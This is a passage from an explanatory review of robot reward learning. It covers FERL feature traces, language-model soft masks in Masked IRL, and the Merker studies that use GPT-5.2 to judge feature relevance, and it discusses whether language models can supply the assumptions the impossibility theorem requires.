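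Separate rewards helped most when each map had three or four of the five terrain types. When every map had all five, the designer had to weigh all of them each time, so dividing the work saved little. When each map had only two, the trade-offs were easy under either method. Separate rewards clearly saved time with five maps, but the saving was not significant with three, seven or nine, although regret was lower with all four numbers of maps.

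The researchers chose the terrain types, the maps and the target routes, so the participants supplied only the weights. The robot then planned with the average weights under its posterior. If none of the maps had lava, it would give lava the average weight under the prior.

### Teaching a robot a new feature

In 2022, Bobu and colleagues tried to get the features themselves from people. In their method, Feature Expansive Reward Learning (FERL), a person demonstrates one feature at a time. To teach closeness to a laptop, for example, the person places the robot's hand above the laptop and moves it away until the distance feels comfortable. The researchers assume that the feature's value falls steadily along this path, which they call a feature trace.

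A single trace provides many comparisons. If it contains 31 states, there are 465 pairs in which the earlier state should have the higher value. A neural network learns a value φ(s) for each state by fitting these pairs with a version of the Boltzmann rule:

P(s has more of the feature than s′) = exp(φ(s)) / [exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′))]

The network also learns to give the starting points of all traces the same high value and the end points the same low value. The robot then learns a weight for the new feature from ordinary demonstrations or corrections. Each feature learned this way represents something a person chose to teach, unlike the features that Deep RLSP extracted from random behaviour.

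An expert taught a real robot arm six features. Four traces were enough for height above the table or distance from a laptop, but a feature for passing between two objects needed more traces. Twelve people with technical backgrounds then used a mouse to teach a simulated arm three features. On average, their features were less accurate than expert-taught features, but not significantly so. They were much more accurate than an untrained network.

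Bobu and colleagues compared FERL with a network that learned the whole reward from raw states. When the robot lacked only one feature, FERL's rewards were closer to the true one, whether an expert or a novice taught that feature. When people taught every feature from scratch, FERL still did better with expert teachers if the reward combined two or three features, but it had no reliable advantage with novice teachers. The novice comparison was somewhat unfair to FERL, because the other network learned from expert demonstrations on the real arm while the novices had to use a mouse.

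The researchers told people which features to teach, so the study does not show whether people would notice a missing feature on their own. The raw state also contained hand-picked information, including the exact position of every object. Accidental correlations between positions and orientations made it difficult to train on both together, so the researchers gave the network only one of the two for each feature. Alice could use FERL to teach her robot about lava, but she would first have to think of lava and have something like it to demonstrate on.

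### Language models as a source of features and goals

A language model might suggest lava to the designer, since people have written a great deal about it. Recent work uses language models to supply several of the designer's inputs. In *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025), the candidate objectives are sentences, and their number can grow or shrink during a conversation. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025), a language model generates hypotheses about what someone prefers and gives each a prior probability. It then reasons about what the person would do under each hypothesis and updates the probabilities when the person acts.

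*AutoToM* (2025) goes further by using a language model to estimate all the probabilities in the inference, including how likely a person's actions are given their beliefs and goals, so the language model supplies the choice model as well as the candidates.

An earlier study, *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024), tested how much the quality of the proposals matters. A program had to guess which word someone was spelling with blocks. A simple language model proposed words, and a model of planning checked them against the person's moves. Checking partly made up for weak proposals. But the program can only choose among the proposed words, so it still depends on the language model to propose the right one.

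In *Masked IRL*, Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025) tested more directly what happens when a language model makes mistakes. A robot arm carries a mug past a table, a laptop and a person. The state is 19 numbers giving the position and angle of the arm's hand and the locations of the objects. Many reward functions over these numbers fit the same few demonstrations, so the researchers also gave the robot an instruction, such as "Stay away from the laptop". GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI language model, used the instruction to mark each number as relevant (m = 1) or irrelevant (m = 0).

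A simple way to use these marks, called a hard mask, is to set every irrelevant number to zero. If GPT-4o wrongly marks the laptop's position as irrelevant, the robot can then never learn to avoid the laptop. Hwang and colleagues instead added a penalty to the training objective:

penalty = λ Σ (1 − mⱼ) |r(s with number j changed) − r(s)|

This soft mask penalizes the reward for depending on numbers marked irrelevant. Strong evidence in the demonstrations that the laptop matters can outweigh the penalty. The designer sets the balance through λ.

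The simulated people could seek, avoid or ignore each of five things, which gives 242 possible preferences. On average, a robot given the instruction without a mask needed 4.7 times as many demonstrations to match one with soft masks. Hard masks worked well when they were correct but poorly when they came from GPT-4o, especially as the number of demonstrations grew. Soft masks still helped when they came from GPT-4o. In a test with real demonstrations, correct soft masks reduced regret by 59.4%. GPT-4o's mistakes lowered that reduction by about a quarter, to 44.8%.

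Hwang and colleagues also tried vague instructions, such as "Stay away" or just "Table". Another model, GPT-5, compared the demonstration with the shortest path and suggested what the person had meant. The masks had the following accuracy when the person cared about only one thing:

| Instruction | Numbers marked relevant that really were | Relevant numbers that GPT-4o marked |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | 53.1% | 91.0% |
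| Vague, then clarified by GPT-5 | 70.5% | 88.2% |
| Clear | 78.9% | 100% |

Clarification removed many false alarms but slightly increased the share of relevant numbers that GPT-4o missed. GPT-5's suggestions included the right meaning 76.4% of the time. The researchers then trained the robot on the most accurate of five rounds of suggestions. Identifying that round required knowing the answers, so the result for vague instructions is somewhat optimistic, though newer language models would probably make fewer mistakes.

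In this method, GPT-4o only masks out some of the 19 numbers that the researchers chose and described to it. If none of those numbers records the position of a cat on the table, masking can't make the robot avoid the cat.

### Telling indifference from neglect

The two 2026 studies by Merker and colleagues use a language model for a judgement that demonstrations cannot settle. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker and colleagues give each feature its own rationality parameter:

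P(ξ | w) ∝ exp(β₁w₁φ₁(ξ) + β₂w₂φ₂(ξ) + …)

If a person pays no attention to the laptop while demonstrating, the β for the laptop is 0, and every laptop weight fits the demonstrations equally well. A person who doesn't care about the laptop, and so has a laptop weight of 0, behaves the same way. This is a small version of the impossibility theorem, because we can't tell from the demonstrations whether the person has no preference about the laptop or has one and failed to act on it.

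The robot judges whether a feature was neglected by comparing how much it varies between demonstrations with how much it varies for simulated demonstrators who either controlled or ignored it. But the distance to an irrelevant apple will also vary widely, so variation alone cannot distinguish the apple from a laptop that matters but was neglected. Merker and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to make this distinction, giving it a description of the task and a list of eight features, four of which mattered, and asking about each feature separately. The robot then asked for new demonstrations in which the demonstrator paid attention to the features it had identified as neglected.

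In simulation, this usually recovered the true reward faster than asking about random features. In a study with 12 people and a real robot arm, naming the neglected feature improved the learned reward by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1. Extra demonstrations without guidance lowered it by 0.018, and first showing people the robot's current behaviour lowered it by 0.016.

Most of this benefit seems to have come from how the robot interpreted the new demonstrations. When it named a feature, it assumed people were attending to that feature and gave it more weight. When the researchers applied the same weighting in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. The researchers had also told the robot which feature to name, so it always named the right one.

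In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker and colleagues turned the language model's judgement into a prior. They asked GPT-5.2 ten times whether each feature was relevant. If most answers were no, the prior pulled that feature's weight towards zero, with a strength proportional to the share of no votes. Six no votes out of ten therefore pulled the weight 60% as strongly as ten did, which is a lot for a nearly even split.

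Neither study deliberately gave the robot wrong judgements about relevance, although Merker and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the initial diagnosis carry over into the prior. The robot would probably be slow to recover from such an error, because it mostly asks about the weights that the prior leaves uncertain.

### Whether language models supply the missing assumptions

Both research groups describe language models as a source of common-sense priors. This suggests that a language model could provide the normative assumptions that the impossibility theorem shows are needed. The theorem concerns what an observer can infer from behaviour and simplicity alone, while a language model has also learned from people's descriptions of their wants, regrets and mistakes. For Bob, the long-time smoker, a model could at least suggest that he wishes he could stop, because its training data includes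 many accounts by smokers who wish they could.

The experiments give this idea some support. Given clear instructions about a single preference, GPT-4o found all the relevant numbers. When GPT-5.2 filtered the features, the robot did well in simulation even though half the objects on its list were distractions, and nobody had to write down that people care more about laptops than apples when a robot is carrying coffee.

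But writing is also behaviour, so the policy in the theorem includes everything a person would write. Someone with exactly opposite values and an exactly opposite planner would write the same sentences about wanting to stop smoking. To learn values from text, we have to assume that people usually mean what they write about their wants and mistakes. That is plausible and fairly weak, much like assuming that someone who walks around a vase wants it intact. Using a language model does not remove the need for this assumption, and training on more text cannot confirm it.

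The experiments also measured agreement with the researchers, who had decided which features mattered. The researchers' task descriptions made the answers easier to guess. For the coffee task, they wrote that the cup was fragile and might slip, and that a person was right beside the table. The results show that a language model can reproduce ordinary judgements about familiar objects, which saves the designer work. They are weaker evidence that it would notice a hazard the designer had left out of the description.

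Ordinary judgements may also be wrong for a particular person. Merker and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 what "a typical human" would consider necessary. That works for hot coffee, but it doesn't show whether Alice, who leaves her study for the kitchen, is giving in to temptation or taking a break she wants. If the language model also supplies the theory of how she chooses, as in *AutoToM*, a mistake about what she wants may go unnoticed even when the predictions are accurate.

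The wording of the question also matters. Merker and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to mark a feature as irrelevant if its importance was unclear, and their later method then holds that feature's weight near zero. With such a prior, the robot in the earlier example would probably cross the unknown cell instead of taking the detour. GPT-5.2 would surely recognize lava as dangerous, but if a hazard is less familiar, this rule makes the robot ignore it, whereas the Lavaland robot would be cautious.

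Merker and colleagues suggest that a robot could name the features it is uncertain about and ask the person whether they matter. The person could then correct the language model where their preferences are unusual. But the robot would ask only about features the language model had kept, so the person would never hear about any that the model had wrongly dismissed.
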